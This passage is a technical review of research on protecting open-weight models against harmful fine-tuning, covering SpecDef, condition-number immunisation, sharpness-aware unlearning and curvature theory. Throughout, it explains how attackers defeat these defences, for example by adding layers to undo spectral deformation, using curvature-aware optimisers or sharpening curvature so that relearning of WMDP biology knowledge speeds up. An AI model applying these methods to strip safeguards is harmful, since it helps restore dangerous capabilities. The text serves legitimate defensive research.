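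Part (a) gives no numerical threshold for "≫". Even the success counts for the digits depend on an unstated cut-off, which must be above 1.9 because R_ill alone had an average RIR of 1.9 and counted as a failure on every pair. One could derive a threshold from the attack budget. If the attacker can run 10,000 steps and the aim is to make a hundredfold cut in the bound take more steps than that, κ_H has to exceed about 2,200. The definition includes neither a budget nor such an aim, so a developer could not use it as it stands to decide on a release.

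The definition also doesn't cover what the model outputs. The bound tracks the distance between the attacker's weights w and the optimal weights w*, but an attacker seldom needs the optimal weights. For example, a binary classifier labels an image correctly once its score is on the correct side of zero. To connect κ_H with harm, a developer would have to add a measure f and a threshold φ, and show by theorem or experiment that f stays below φ while w is still far from w*.

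For squared loss, the Hessian is the same at every w, so κ is a single number. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the model gives to the correct label. Its Hessian changes with w, so a κ that is large at the start of an attack may not stay large.

### Delay without loss of capability

Suppose that θ is invertible, so that one can recover the input exactly from the features. For any weights v that an attacker might use on the raw inputs, the weights w = θ⁻¹v give the same predictions on the immunised features, because

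Xθw = Xθθ⁻¹v = Xv.

The attacker can therefore still reach the same lowest harmful loss as before. This kind of immunisation can delay an attacker but cannot stop one who keeps fine-tuning, so it provides at most weak resistance under the 2024 conditions. The same equation makes part (c) hold exactly for linear models, as Zheng and colleagues note. The released model performs as well as before on the harmless task because θ preserves all the information, including what the attacker wants.

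A defender could instead choose a non-invertible θ, which destroys information. With K_H = diag(4, 1), the matrix θ = diag(0, 1) permanently deletes the first coordinate. If the harmful labels depend on that coordinate, training on these features cannot bring the loss down to its old minimum. But the harmful Hessian becomes diag(0, 1), whose only non-zero singular value is 1, so κ_H falls from 4 to 1 and the model fails part (a). The definition can therefore exclude a permanent obstacle, the only kind that could give strong resistance here, while admitting a temporary one.

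### Training methods that do not depend on κ

The convergence bound applies to gradient descent, which uses only the slope. Newton's method also uses the curvature:

w_new = w − H⁻¹ × gradient.

For a squared loss, the gradient at w is H(w − w*). Multiplying it by H⁻¹ leaves w − w*, so the first step lands on w*. This works from any starting point and for any finite κ, apart from rounding errors, which become serious only when κ is extremely large. In the worked example, the attacker needs one step with or without immunisation, whereas the bound for gradient descent gave 17 steps without it and 72 with it.

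In the setting of Definition 3.1, this method takes little computation. The Hessian has 79 rows in the house-price experiment and 784 in the digit experiment, and an ordinary computer can solve a system of equations of that size almost instantly. The immunisation algorithm solves systems of the same size during training. In their survey of related work, Zheng and colleagues mention preconditioning, a long-established technique that lowers κ by multiplying a badly conditioned problem by a suitable matrix. They note that researchers have recently begun to use it in deep learning, but do not consider what it would mean for an attacker.

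The objection is weaker for large language models, because their full Hessian is too large to store or invert. Attackers must instead use approximations, such as common optimisers that rescale the step for each parameter separately. This rescaling can remove some of the mismatch between steep and shallow directions. Later researchers tested whether immunised models withstand a change of optimiser.

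## February 2026: control of training speed and its proved limit

Zheng and colleagues could calculate curvature directly because their attacker trained only one layer. A language model's full Hessian, the matrix that describes this curvature, is too large to calculate directly. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues instead control the Hessian through the network's weight matrices, which a developer can inspect and change one at a time. When their defence, spectral deformation (SpecDef), changed the weights enough, ordinary fine-tuning failed at every learning rate they tried. They also proved that an attacker who knows about such a defence can undo it with moderate effort.

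Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues first presented the idea at a workshop in 2025, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. They described a "lock" that makes training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. They compared it with digital rights management, the technical locks on films and e-books, which the law protects against circumvention. Their first version used an iterative algorithm to find suitable weights, while the 2026 version calculates them directly.

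### Resistance as a count of training steps

In the 2026 paper, resistance is the number of steps an attacker needs to bring the harmful loss down to a chosen level. This resembles t_φ in the definition of weak resistance, but uses a target loss instead of a harmfulness threshold.

Rosati and colleagues take two formulas for this number from optimisation theory. Let S be the fastest rate at which the slope can change anywhere in the landscape, which is at least as large as σ_max, the largest singular value of the Hessian. Let d be the distance from the released parameters to the point where training settles. Gradient descent finds a point with a slope of at most ε within

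(S × d / ε)²

steps. If the loss is bowl-shaped, Nesterov's method, the fastest possible kind of training that uses only slopes, comes within ε of the lowest loss in

√(2S d² / ε) − 1

steps. Doubling S quadruples the first number and raises the second by about 41%.

Increasing d is difficult because a pretrained model already lies close to good parameters for most tasks, and earlier attempts to move it further away had failed. A defender could also try to trap the attacker in a valley where the loss is high, but such valleys are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and the randomness of ordinary training can carry the attacker out of them. The remaining option is to change S, which means changing the curvature.

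Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, although the paper presents them as minimums, so neither rules out faster training. The better argument for slow training is the limit on the learning rate. If σ_max is a million, plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss diverges unless the learning rate stays below two millionths. Even this argument depends on more than σ_max. Multiplying the whole loss by 1,000 multiplies σ_max and every slope by 1,000, so an attacker who divides the learning rate by 1,000 follows exactly the same path in the same number of steps.

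In practice, Rosati and colleagues rely on a minimum effective learning rate. They report that many language models stop learning below about 10⁻⁶ because the updates become too small to matter. If the curvature is so high that stable training requires a rate below this minimum, the attacker's training either diverges or makes no progress. The minimum is an observation about particular models and training methods rather than a theorem, and the defence depends heavily on it.

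### From one weight matrix to the whole Hessian

Theorem 3 in the paper connects σ_max to the weights. A network with three layers and a single weight in each shows how. Leave out the activation functions, which bend the signal between layers, and set the input to 1. The output is then

w₃ × w₂ × w₁.

The slope of the output along w₁ is w₃w₂, which changes at a rate of w₂ as w₃ changes, so the Hessian of the output has an entry equal to w₂. A matrix's largest singular value is never smaller than its largest entry, so if w₂ is 1,000, σ_max is at least 1,000.

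In a real three-layer network the weights are matrices, and the entry becomes a block of the Hessian, a product of three matrices:

A × W₂ᵀ × C.

A depends on the input and the slopes of the first activation functions, C depends on the slopes of the second ones, and W₂ᵀ is the middle weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The whole Hessian stretches some vector at least as much as any of its blocks does. The theorem then gives

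σ_max(Hessian) ≥ σ(A) × σ_max(W₂) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂,

where σ(A) and σ(C) are whichever singular values of A and C make the bound tightest. The two cosines lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the directions that one matrix produces match those that the next one amplifies. If they match badly, a cosine can be zero, and the theorem then guarantees nothing, however large W₂ is.

Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on tiny networks whose Hessians they could compute in full. When the largest singular value of the chosen weight matrix was 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true σ_max of a three-layer network averaged 580. At 5,000, the averages were about 1,470 and 3,518. The bound held in every case and grew at about the same rate as the true value.

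The guarantee applies to the curvature of the network's output, but attackers train on the loss. The loss Hessian is the sum of two terms, one of which is the output's curvature multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output. That slope shrinks as the model learns the attacker's data, so the guarantee is strongest at the beginning of an attack and may weaken later, as the paper acknowledges.

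### Definition 5 and SpecDef

A developer cannot simply enlarge a weight matrix, because that would change what the model outputs. Definition 5 therefore sets two conditions on a change from parameters θ to θ′:

σ_max(H(θ′)) ≥ c,

distance between the functions f_θ′ and f_θ ≤ ε.

The first condition, spectral control, requires curvature of at least c, which the defender should be able to set as high as they like. The second requires the outputs to stay nearly the same, within a tolerance ε. If ε is zero, the change is a function-preserving reparameterisation.

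SpecDef meets both conditions by increasing a weight matrix's largest singular values and adding a layer that cancels the effect. Suppose the matrix is diag(3, 1), which stretches one direction threefold and leaves the other unchanged. SpecDef multiplies the larger singular value, 3, by a factor α. If α is 1,000, the matrix becomes diag(3000, 1), and SpecDef inserts a layer diag(1/1000, 1) directly after it. Together the two layers still compute diag(3, 1). In most of the language-model experiments, Rosati and colleagues changed the 25 largest singular values of matrices in five randomly chosen layers. Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, took less than 15 seconds.

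The three-weight network also shows why the cancelling layer does not cancel the curvature. If w₂ is replaced with b = 1,000w₂ and a weight a = 1/1,000 is added, the output is w₃ × a × b × w₁. The Hessian entry for w₁ and w₃ is a × b, which still equals w₂, but the entry for w₁ and a is w₃ × b, which is 1,000 times w₃w₂. Anyone who trains all the weights therefore faces much higher curvature. The paper's written proof uses w₁ and w₃, for which the increase cancels out. The conclusion still holds because it is true for w₁ and a, the pair of layers that Rosati and colleagues used in their numerical check.

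Even with α at one billion, SpecDef changed the released model's standard benchmark scores by at most one point on general knowledge, science questions and two tests of common-sense reasoning. It therefore comfortably meets the 2024 stability condition.

### Identical outputs, different resistance

Two models can thus give the same answer to every question and still respond very differently to fine-tuning. A tester cannot tell them apart by questioning them, and would have to examine the weights or run an attack. A low harm score at release also does not show whether a model is resistant, because both models have the same score.

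*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) had already made the mathematical point in a debate unrelated to attackers. Many researchers believed that networks do well on new data when training ends in a flat region of the loss, where the curvature is low. Dinh and colleagues objected that anyone can change the curvature without changing the network's predictions.

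Their argument uses a property of the rectifier, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. One can therefore multiply the weights before a rectifier by any positive number and divide the weights after it by the same number without changing any prediction. Dinh and his co-authors call the two settings of the weights "observationally equivalent" and prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent whose σ_max is as large as one likes.

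Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the output be w₁w₂, let the correct answer be 1, and let the loss be ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the loss is zero and the Hessian is

[ 1 1 ; 1 1 ],

with a largest singular value of 2. At w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10, the output is still 1 and the loss still zero, but the Hessian is

[ 100 1 ; 1 0.01 ],

with a largest singular value of about 100. Near the first setting gradient descent is stable at learning rates up to 1, and near the second only up to 0.02.

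Dinh and colleagues argued that this undermined flatness as an explanation of how well a network generalises, because generalisation depends only on the function the network computes. Fine-tuning also depends on the parameters, so Rosati and colleagues could use the same freedom as a defence. They had to adapt it because the activation functions in most language models lack the rectifier's scaling property. SpecDef therefore puts its extra layer next to the changed matrix, with no activation function in between.

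Curvature depends on how a function is parameterised. Dinh and colleagues also note in the 2017 paper that other researchers had made training easier by reparameterising to move from regions of high curvature to better-behaved ones. Like the defender, an attacker with the weights can reparameterise the model. A criterion that measures σ_max only at θ₀ therefore describes one version of the released model, and the attacker may start from another.

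### Earlier defences at several learning rates

Before testing SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier methods, mostly on Llama models with eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP and measured its accuracy on 255 others. Each run lasted up to 510 steps and stopped early if accuracy passed 60%. They did three runs at each of five learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps for some of the models at four of the rates. ELM erases a subject from a trained model. The last row is for the model O'Brien and colleagues trained on strictly filtered data.

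| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | not reported | not reported | not within 510 | 126 |

Every earlier defence failed at some learning rate. At 10⁻⁶, TAR's accuracy was still only 31% after 510 steps, so someone who tested only that rate would have judged it resistant. At 10⁻⁵, its accuracy passed 60% after about 66 steps, well short of the hundreds of steps that Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed.

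Each step in this experiment also used only six questions, so TAR failed after about 400 questions. However, the attacker trained on questions from the same benchmark that measured the result. The unprotected Llama's score rose from 48% to above 60% after only 60 questions at the highest learning rate. That is too few to teach a model much biology, so some of the improvement probably came from learning how the test works. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the defences do not keep WMDP scores low, but weaker evidence about how much useful knowledge the attacker recovered.

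### SpecDef at high multipliers

Rosati and colleagues then applied SpecDef to the ELM model and ran the same attack. They count a run as diverged when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled. With α at 10,000, all three runs diverged at every learning rate, and accuracy ended between 17% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The defence therefore succeeds by making the attacked model collapse. The theory suggested that training would be slow, but the attacked models broke down within about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues count this as success because an attacker wants a working model, the reason Henderson and colleagues gave in 2022. As with other defences that rely on collapse, the attacker can start again with a smaller learning rate. Rosati and colleagues answer this objection with the learning-rate floor of 10⁻⁶, which they tested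 with runs of 510 steps, but much longer attacks remain untested.

Another experiment used LoRA on three layers of gpt-oss-20b to fine-tune it on harmful answers from BeaverTails. The unprotected model passed a harm score of 0.6 after 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With the multiplier α at 1,000, some runs still produced a harmful model. With α at 10,000, every run diverged within ten steps. The multiplier that worked for an eight-billion-parameter model was therefore also enough for a larger model, and against an attacker who trains only a small correction to the weights.

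The effect also depends on which matrix is changed. Rosati and colleagues tested this by changing a single matrix in Llama. Changing either of two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, where the model combines information from different words, kept the harm score below 0.06 at every depth they tried. Changing another kind in the later layers left the score at about 0.55. They suggest that the less effective kinds of matrix carry little or no signal in many directions, which is where Theorem 3's guarantee is weakest.

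Newton's method had been an obvious objection to the condition-number definition, since it corrects for curvature. Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef against three optimisers that use approximate information about curvature or the shape of the weight matrices. One of them, Muon, trained the protected model at a multiplier α of 1,000, where AdamW, the standard optimiser in most of their tests, had diverged in most runs. All Muon runs diverged at 100,000. The other two optimisers failed at lower multipliers. A better optimiser therefore raises the multiplier the defender needs, but it did not defeat the defence in these tests.

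The experiments on image models used the similarity gap ratio from the work on IMMA. In one test, an attacker tried to restore Van Gogh's style to a model protected with an α of 10,000. The ratio was 44 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and −8 at 10⁻⁶. A lower learning rate requires a higher α, as the theory predicts. With α at one billion, the ratio was 77 at every learning rate, because every picture came out black.

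### Moderate multipliers can help the attacker

A small increase in curvature often makes a model less resistant to harmful fine-tuning, although one would expect it to add a little resistance. The table shows the results of harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, for an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and for the released RepNoise model. Each cell gives the average number of steps until the harm score passed 0.6, the model diverged or the run ended, followed by the final harm score.

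| Multiplier α | Llama 3.1 8B | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 293 steps, 0.62 | 2,597 steps, 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 33 steps, 0.67 (some runs diverged) | 40 steps, 0.71 |
| 2,500 | 20 steps, 0.65 (some runs diverged) | 23 steps, 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, 0.62 (some runs diverged) | 16 steps, 0.58 (all diverged) |
| 1,000,000 | 10 steps, 0.04 (all diverged) | 10 steps, 0.01 (all diverged) |

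The Llama figures are hard to interpret because the classifier sometimes rates broken text as harmful. The RepNoise figures are clearer because no run with a multiplier of 1,000 or 2,500 diverged, so the harmful models still wrote fluent text. At this learning rate, RepNoise alone withstood 2,597 steps, and adding SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000 cut that to 40.

The example with two weights suggests why. AdamW rescales each update, so the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly on the slope. Moving w₁ by 0.001 changes the output by 0.001 near w₁ = w₂ = 1, but by 0.01 near w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. As the weights become more unequal, each step at first takes the attacker further, but eventually the steps overshoot and training diverges. Rosati and colleagues give a similar explanation and say that SpecDef is meant only for the range in which training diverges.

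This is a problem for Definition 5, which requires curvature of at least c but does not specify c. A model with a moderate multiplier can satisfy the definition for a fairly large c and still be far easier to attack than the original. The size of c that protects a model depends on the architecture, the layers, the learning rate and the optimiser, so a developer has to find it by running attacks. The paper describes such a procedure as a kind of certification, but a geometric definition was supposed to make those attacks unnecessary.

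RepNoise, TAR and similar earlier defences had not worked by raising curvature. In the models they produced, no weight matrix had an average singular value noticeably different from the original model's, and the largest singular values stayed at about 15 or below. Rosati and colleagues suspected that these defences instead make the loss unusually flat for the harmful data. They tested this with a mild function-preserving change that sharpened the curvature. At the learning rate they used, the RepNoise model had not reached 60% on WMDP within 510 steps, but after the change it took 26 steps. An attacker could therefore make the model faster to fine-tune on harmful data without changing its outputs.

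### The loss of trainability

SpecDef makes training harder on any data, harmful or not. One advantage over earlier defences is that the developer does not need to guess what the attacker will train on, so the generalisation condition is no longer a problem.

The protection also makes harmless training harder, so a hospital that wants to adapt a protected model to its own notes meets the same obstacle as someone who wants to build a weapon. Such a model can still count as immunised under the 2024 definition, where trainability is optional, but it would fail part (b) of Zheng and colleagues' definition if training on harmless data became harder. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future methods might tie the large singular values to directions that only harmful data use. As with the condition number, this will be hard when harmful and harmless tasks share inputs.

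In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) treat the loss of trainability as the aim. They call defences against all adaptation "model locking", and note that people can still run, inspect and audit a locked model on their own machines.

### Theorems 7 and 8

Theorem 7 limits the options for finding a defence that satisfies Definition 5 and is harder to undo than SpecDef. It shows that any defence satisfying the definition for arbitrarily large c must change the weight matrices. The theorem assumes that inputs are bounded and that the other parts of the network, such as activation functions, cannot amplify signals or slopes without limit. The Hessian consists of sums and products of inputs, activation slopes and weights, so if the first two are bounded, only the weights can make σ_max arbitrarily large.

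Theorem 8 puts a price on undoing such a change. Suppose the network has n weight matrices and M is the largest singular value among them. By adding at most (k − 1)n layers, an attacker can bring the largest singular value down to

M^(1/k)

and keep the same outputs. If M is 10⁶, then k = 2 brings it down to 1,000 with at most n extra layers, and k = 3 brings it down to 100 with at most 2n.

The attacker's work rises in proportion to k, but the defender has to raise M exponentially to keep up. Suppose training works again once the largest singular value is 100. Against an M of 10⁶, the attacker needs 2n extra layers. If the defender squares M to 10¹², making the curvature a million times greater, the attacker needs 5n extra layers, two and a half times as many.

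The experiments fit this pattern. Rosati and colleagues protected one layer of Llama with multipliers of 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁹. Adding one, two and three layers, respectively, was enough to restore relearning, which then took 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 for the unprotected model. They also protected every layer of a smaller model with 360 million parameters. Undoing that defence required making the model about four times as large for a multiplier of 10⁵, six times for 10⁶ and ten times for 10⁷. With 10⁷, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. This is inconvenient for an attacker, but many gaming graphics cards have enough memory.

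Theorem 8 gives an amount of resources that is sufficient for the attack, but an attack that needs fewer may exist. Rosati and colleagues consider more efficient general attacks unlikely, but they concede that SpecDef includes nothing to hide its extra layers and that an attacker who recognises them could reverse the change. Sakamoto and colleagues likewise argue that an informed attacker can detect and reverse any defence built on known symmetries with negligible effort.

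Rosati and colleagues write that the limit covers any method that works by maximising training time, but the two theorems prove it only for methods that raise σ_max. The wider claim also depends on their arguments against high-loss valleys and greater distances, which are plausible but not proofs. They report that defences that flatten the loss are even easier to defeat, and the RepNoise result supports this, but they also write that their framework does not rule out such methods as a class. A better defence might control the directions in which the loss is flat as well as how flat it is.

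### Safety and security

Rosati and colleagues use the terms "safety regime" and "security regime" to define the scope of their defence. In the safety regime there is no adversary. For example, a company might accidentally remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on customer records, or a model in reinforcement learning might drift towards harmful answers because they earn a high reward. The defence can be useful there because nobody is trying to get round it, and it may help a developer show that it acted responsibly.

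The paper offers little hope for the whole approach in the security regime, where people with varying skill and money set out to remove the safeguards. Even a defence that took a large training budget to overcome would deter only attackers with few skills or resources, and would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. For real guarantees, the paper points to methods from other fields, such as hardware that checks which software it is running and encryption that permits only certain computations.

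The distinction is sensible, but SpecDef fits the safety regime less well than it might seem. It protects the company with the customer records by making that company's fine-tuning fail altogether, so most such companies would switch to a model they can train.

### From steps to cost

The attack in Theorem 8 also exposes a weakness in counting steps. In the single-layer experiment, the repaired model relearned in about as many steps as the unprotected one. Almost all of the remaining burden came from the size of the model and the time each step took, which a step count does not measure.

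Sakamoto and colleagues measure resistance in GPU-hours, the time for which an attacker must occupy a graphics processor. Let C(f → p) be the cheapest way of bringing the original model f to performance p on some task, and C(g → p) the same for the protected model g. Protection by a factor F means that

C(g → p) ≥ F × C(f → p)

for every task and every p. The minimum runs over everything the attacker can actually carry out, including changes to the architecture and the search for good settings. The attacker knows how the defence works but cannot afford to pretrain or distil a comparable model.

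This definition deals directly with identical functions. If an attacker can convert g back into f, then

C(g → p) ≤ cost of conversion + C(f → p).

A reparameterisation that takes little compute to reverse therefore has an F close to 1 on any task that requires much training, however large its σ_max. The definition is hard to verify because it covers every task and every feasible attack. It also sets no absolute level of safety. If stripping a model's safeguards costs 20 cents, as in the early experiment on OpenAI's service, a hundredfold protection raises the cost to 20 dollars.

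Sakamoto and colleagues' own defence replaces parts of the network with much deeper ones that compute nearly the same function but need far more memory during training. None of the informed attacks they tried made fine-tuning efficient again. However, their proved lower bound on F covers only an attacker who fine-tunes in the most straightforward way and keeps every intermediate result in memory.

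## 2025 to 2026: curvature around the safe behaviour

Zheng et al. and Rosati et al. wanted the attacker's loss to be badly conditioned or steep, because steep directions limit the learning rate. Other researchers instead want flatness in a safety loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests or lacks forbidden knowledge. If this loss is flat around the released parameters, small changes to the parameters have little effect on the safe behaviour.

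If the parameters drift a distance d from a minimum of the safety loss, in a direction with curvature s, the loss rises by about ½sd². For d = 0.1, the rise is 0.005 if s is 1 and 0.5 if s is 100, so the defender wants low curvature in the safety loss. The defender may want high curvature in the harmful loss, because it limits plain gradient descent to smaller learning rates. The learning rate must stay below 0.02 if the curvature is 100, but can go up to 2 if the curvature is 1.

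A model can have both properties as long as the two losses are different functions. The properties conflict if the harmful loss is the safety loss with its sign reversed, because reversing the sign does not change the size of any curvature.

### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured this kind of flatness directly, without training anything. They took four open-weight chat models, added random changes of increasing size to the weights, and put 80 harmful requests to each altered model. The models stayed about as safe as before until the changes reached a certain size, beyond which safety collapsed almost at once. General ability instead peaked at the released weights and declined gradually. Peng and colleagues called the safe region a "safety basin".

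They also proposed a score, VISAGE, which averages

100 − S(θ + αd)

over random directions d and sizes α up to half the norm of the weights. S is the percentage of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, and the average leaves out points where S has reached 100. VISAGE therefore measures how deep the basin is, whereas an attacker would care more about how wide it is.

Llama 2 Chat scored 85 and Vicuna, another chat model, scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama complied with 85% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89%. The higher-scoring model complied less often, as predicted, but two models are weak evidence, and ten examples were enough to move both out of their basins.

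Ten examples are enough because an attacker's training moves the model in a particular direction rather than a random one. In a model with seven billion parameters, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/84,000 with any fixed direction, so a large random change hardly moves the model along the path that harmful training takes. Peng and colleagues make the same point to explain why they could not plot their fine-tuning runs on random axes.

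The basin also depends on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Removing it lowered one Mistral model's VISAGE score from 74 to 21, and anyone running the weights themselves can remove it.

*AsFT* (2025) turns the idea into a formal definition with a threshold, but keeps the random directions. A version that covers attackers would have to hold in every direction:

S(θ₀ + δ) ≤ φ for every change δ of length at most ρ.

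### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, trained models towards a condition of this worst-case kind. Unlearning removes a capability from a trained model, and relearning trains it back in. Their forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has unlearned the material, and ℓ_r is the ordinary loss on material it should keep. They let an imaginary opponent move the parameters by up to ρ and solve

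minimise over θ: [ maximum of ℓ_f(θ + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ ] + λℓ_r(θ).

This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing method for helping networks generalise, applied to the forget loss. Finding the worst δ exactly would be too slow, so SAM takes one step of length ρ straight up the slope, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. For small ρ, the first part of the objective is approximately

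ℓ_f(θ) + ρ × (length of the gradient of ℓ_f at θ).

SAM thus penalises slope. Curvature affects training because the derivative of that extra term is the Hessian multiplied by the uphill direction. The penalty does not directly constrain curvature in other directions.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, with three ways of unlearning the biology that WMDP covers. The attacker then trained the model on a few of the forgotten texts. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where lower is better for the defender and guessing gives about 25%. Each attack result is an average over five random selections of texts.

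| Unlearning method | Before attack | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| GradDiff | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff with SAM | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

SAM helped in every case, and NPO's score on general knowledge fell only from 44% to 42%. SAM helped RMU least, probably because RMU edits only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can train all of them.

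These attacks are very small, though. With a threshold of 40% accuracy, NPO with SAM withstands one pass through 20 texts but fails against the other two attacks, so it is weakly resistant at best, and only for a tiny attack budget.

A larger ρ can make a model lose knowledge it should keep, though it might also protect against longer attacks. Fan and colleagues used 0.01. When they tried 0.1 in making a model forget the Harry Potter books, it scored 24 on the knowledge it should have kept, compared with 35 for unlearning without SAM.

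Other ways of smoothing the loss also helped, including averaging the forget loss over random changes to the weights and averaging the weights from several points in training. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that averages of several unlearned models resist relearning better, and attributes this to a smoother loss. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) adds the same slope penalty to widen what it calls the "relearn margin".

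### Flatness and larger learning rates

Fan and colleagues derived their objective by assuming that the attacker's loss is exactly −ℓ_f. The two kinds of criterion conflict in this case, because a flat forget loss means the harmful loss is flat too. Rosati and colleagues object that simply reducing curvature is unlikely to work, since it lets the attacker train stably at a larger learning rate.

If a model is safe everywhere within a distance of 0.01 from its starting parameters, and each training step moves the parameters by at most 0.0001, an attacker needs at least 100 steps to leave that region. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the length of each step and halves that minimum. A safe radius therefore guarantees a minimum number of steps only if something else limits the learning rate.

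Rosati and colleagues tested NPO with and without SAM at several learning rates, as part of a comparison of defences. SAM's advantage was small at best. At 10⁻⁶, neither model passed 60% on WMDP biology within 510 steps, and the one with SAM ended at 46% rather than 51%. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the models passed 60% after an average of 73 steps with SAM and 66 without, and at 10⁻⁵ after 43 and 40. The gap was wider at 3 × 10⁻⁵, at 63 steps with SAM and 46 without, but individual runs varied too widely for this to mean much. The attack was also harsher than Fan and colleagues' own, because it trained on questions from the benchmark itself.

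The condition number suggests a reply to the objection: if a few directions stay steep, the attacker cannot raise the learning rate, and progress along the flat ones stays slow. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, derive a similar effect for a model's internal representations. In their simplified model of training, the share of an unlearning change that the attacker reverses along direction k after T steps is about

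1 − exp(−cσ_k²T),

where σ_k² is how much the representations vary in that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover.

Xiao and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods mostly change the high-variance directions, where relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. They report that SAM has the same weakness. Pushing one method's changes into the low-variance directions lowered accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions after relearning only from 56% to 52%. Adding an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients lowered it to 32%, but that technique alone lowered it to 37%.

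This kind of protection depends on the attacker leaving the released model's geometry unchanged. Rosati and colleagues applied their mild function-preserving sharpening to the NPO model with SAM. At a learning rate where the model had previously withstood 510 steps, it now lasted about 70, practically the same as NPO without SAM.

*Antibody* (2026) goes further by flattening the harmful loss itself, so that harmful examples in a fine-tuning dataset have less influence on the model. This is more promising for a fine-tuning service that fixes the learning rate than for open weights, whose users can raise the rate.

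### The quartic law

Two papers from 2026 use curvature to explain why safety training is fragile. Both study harmless fine-tuning, in which nobody is trying to remove the safeguards.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that training a model on mathematics problems often weakens its safety. This is surprising because safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in parameter space, which a random update to billions of parameters would almost entirely miss.

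They measure safety by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and they assume that the released model already matches those answers perfectly. The loss of safety after a small change Δθ is then approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the product of the log-probability's slopes along parameters i and j, averaged over the model's answers. If the starting point is perfect, F is also the Hessian of the safety loss. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, but they say weaker local conditions are enough.

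Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- F has a few large eigenvalues (curvatures), all at least λ, and the rest are negligible. The corresponding directions are the sensitive ones.
- The first fine-tuning step almost misses the sensitive directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them, with a strength of at least γ.

Two parameters are enough to see the effect. Let x matter for the new task and y for safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x + cxy. At the starting point, x = y = 0, the slope along y is zero, so training moves only x. But the slope along y is cx, which grows as x moves. After a short time t (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), x is about t and y is about −ct²/2. If the safety loss is ½sy², it has risen to about

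sc²t⁴/8.

With s = 100 and c = 1, the damage is 0.00125 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so safety appears intact for a while and then seems to fail suddenly.

Springer and colleagues' general result has the same form. The loss of safety grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴ early in training. However, if the first step overlaps with the sensitive directions by a small amount ε, their estimate of the drift is positive only after t = 2ε/γ. Their approximation of the safety loss also has an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for very short times. The quartic law therefore applies in a window where both errors are small, and the three conditions alone do not ensure that such a window exists.

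To test parts of the theory, Springer and colleagues estimated F for two small language models from 100 safe answers and found a few large eigenvalues, as expected. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score by putting the actual change in the weights into the formula for the safety loss. A judge model rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

Full fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of the Llama model from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 on three ordinary datasets, to 3.65 on bad medical advice and to 4.51 on openly harmful data. The overlap score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the others, but it missed a set of 100 harmless-looking instructions that raised harmfulness to 3.70. These instructions were chosen because their gradients were similar to those of harmful data.

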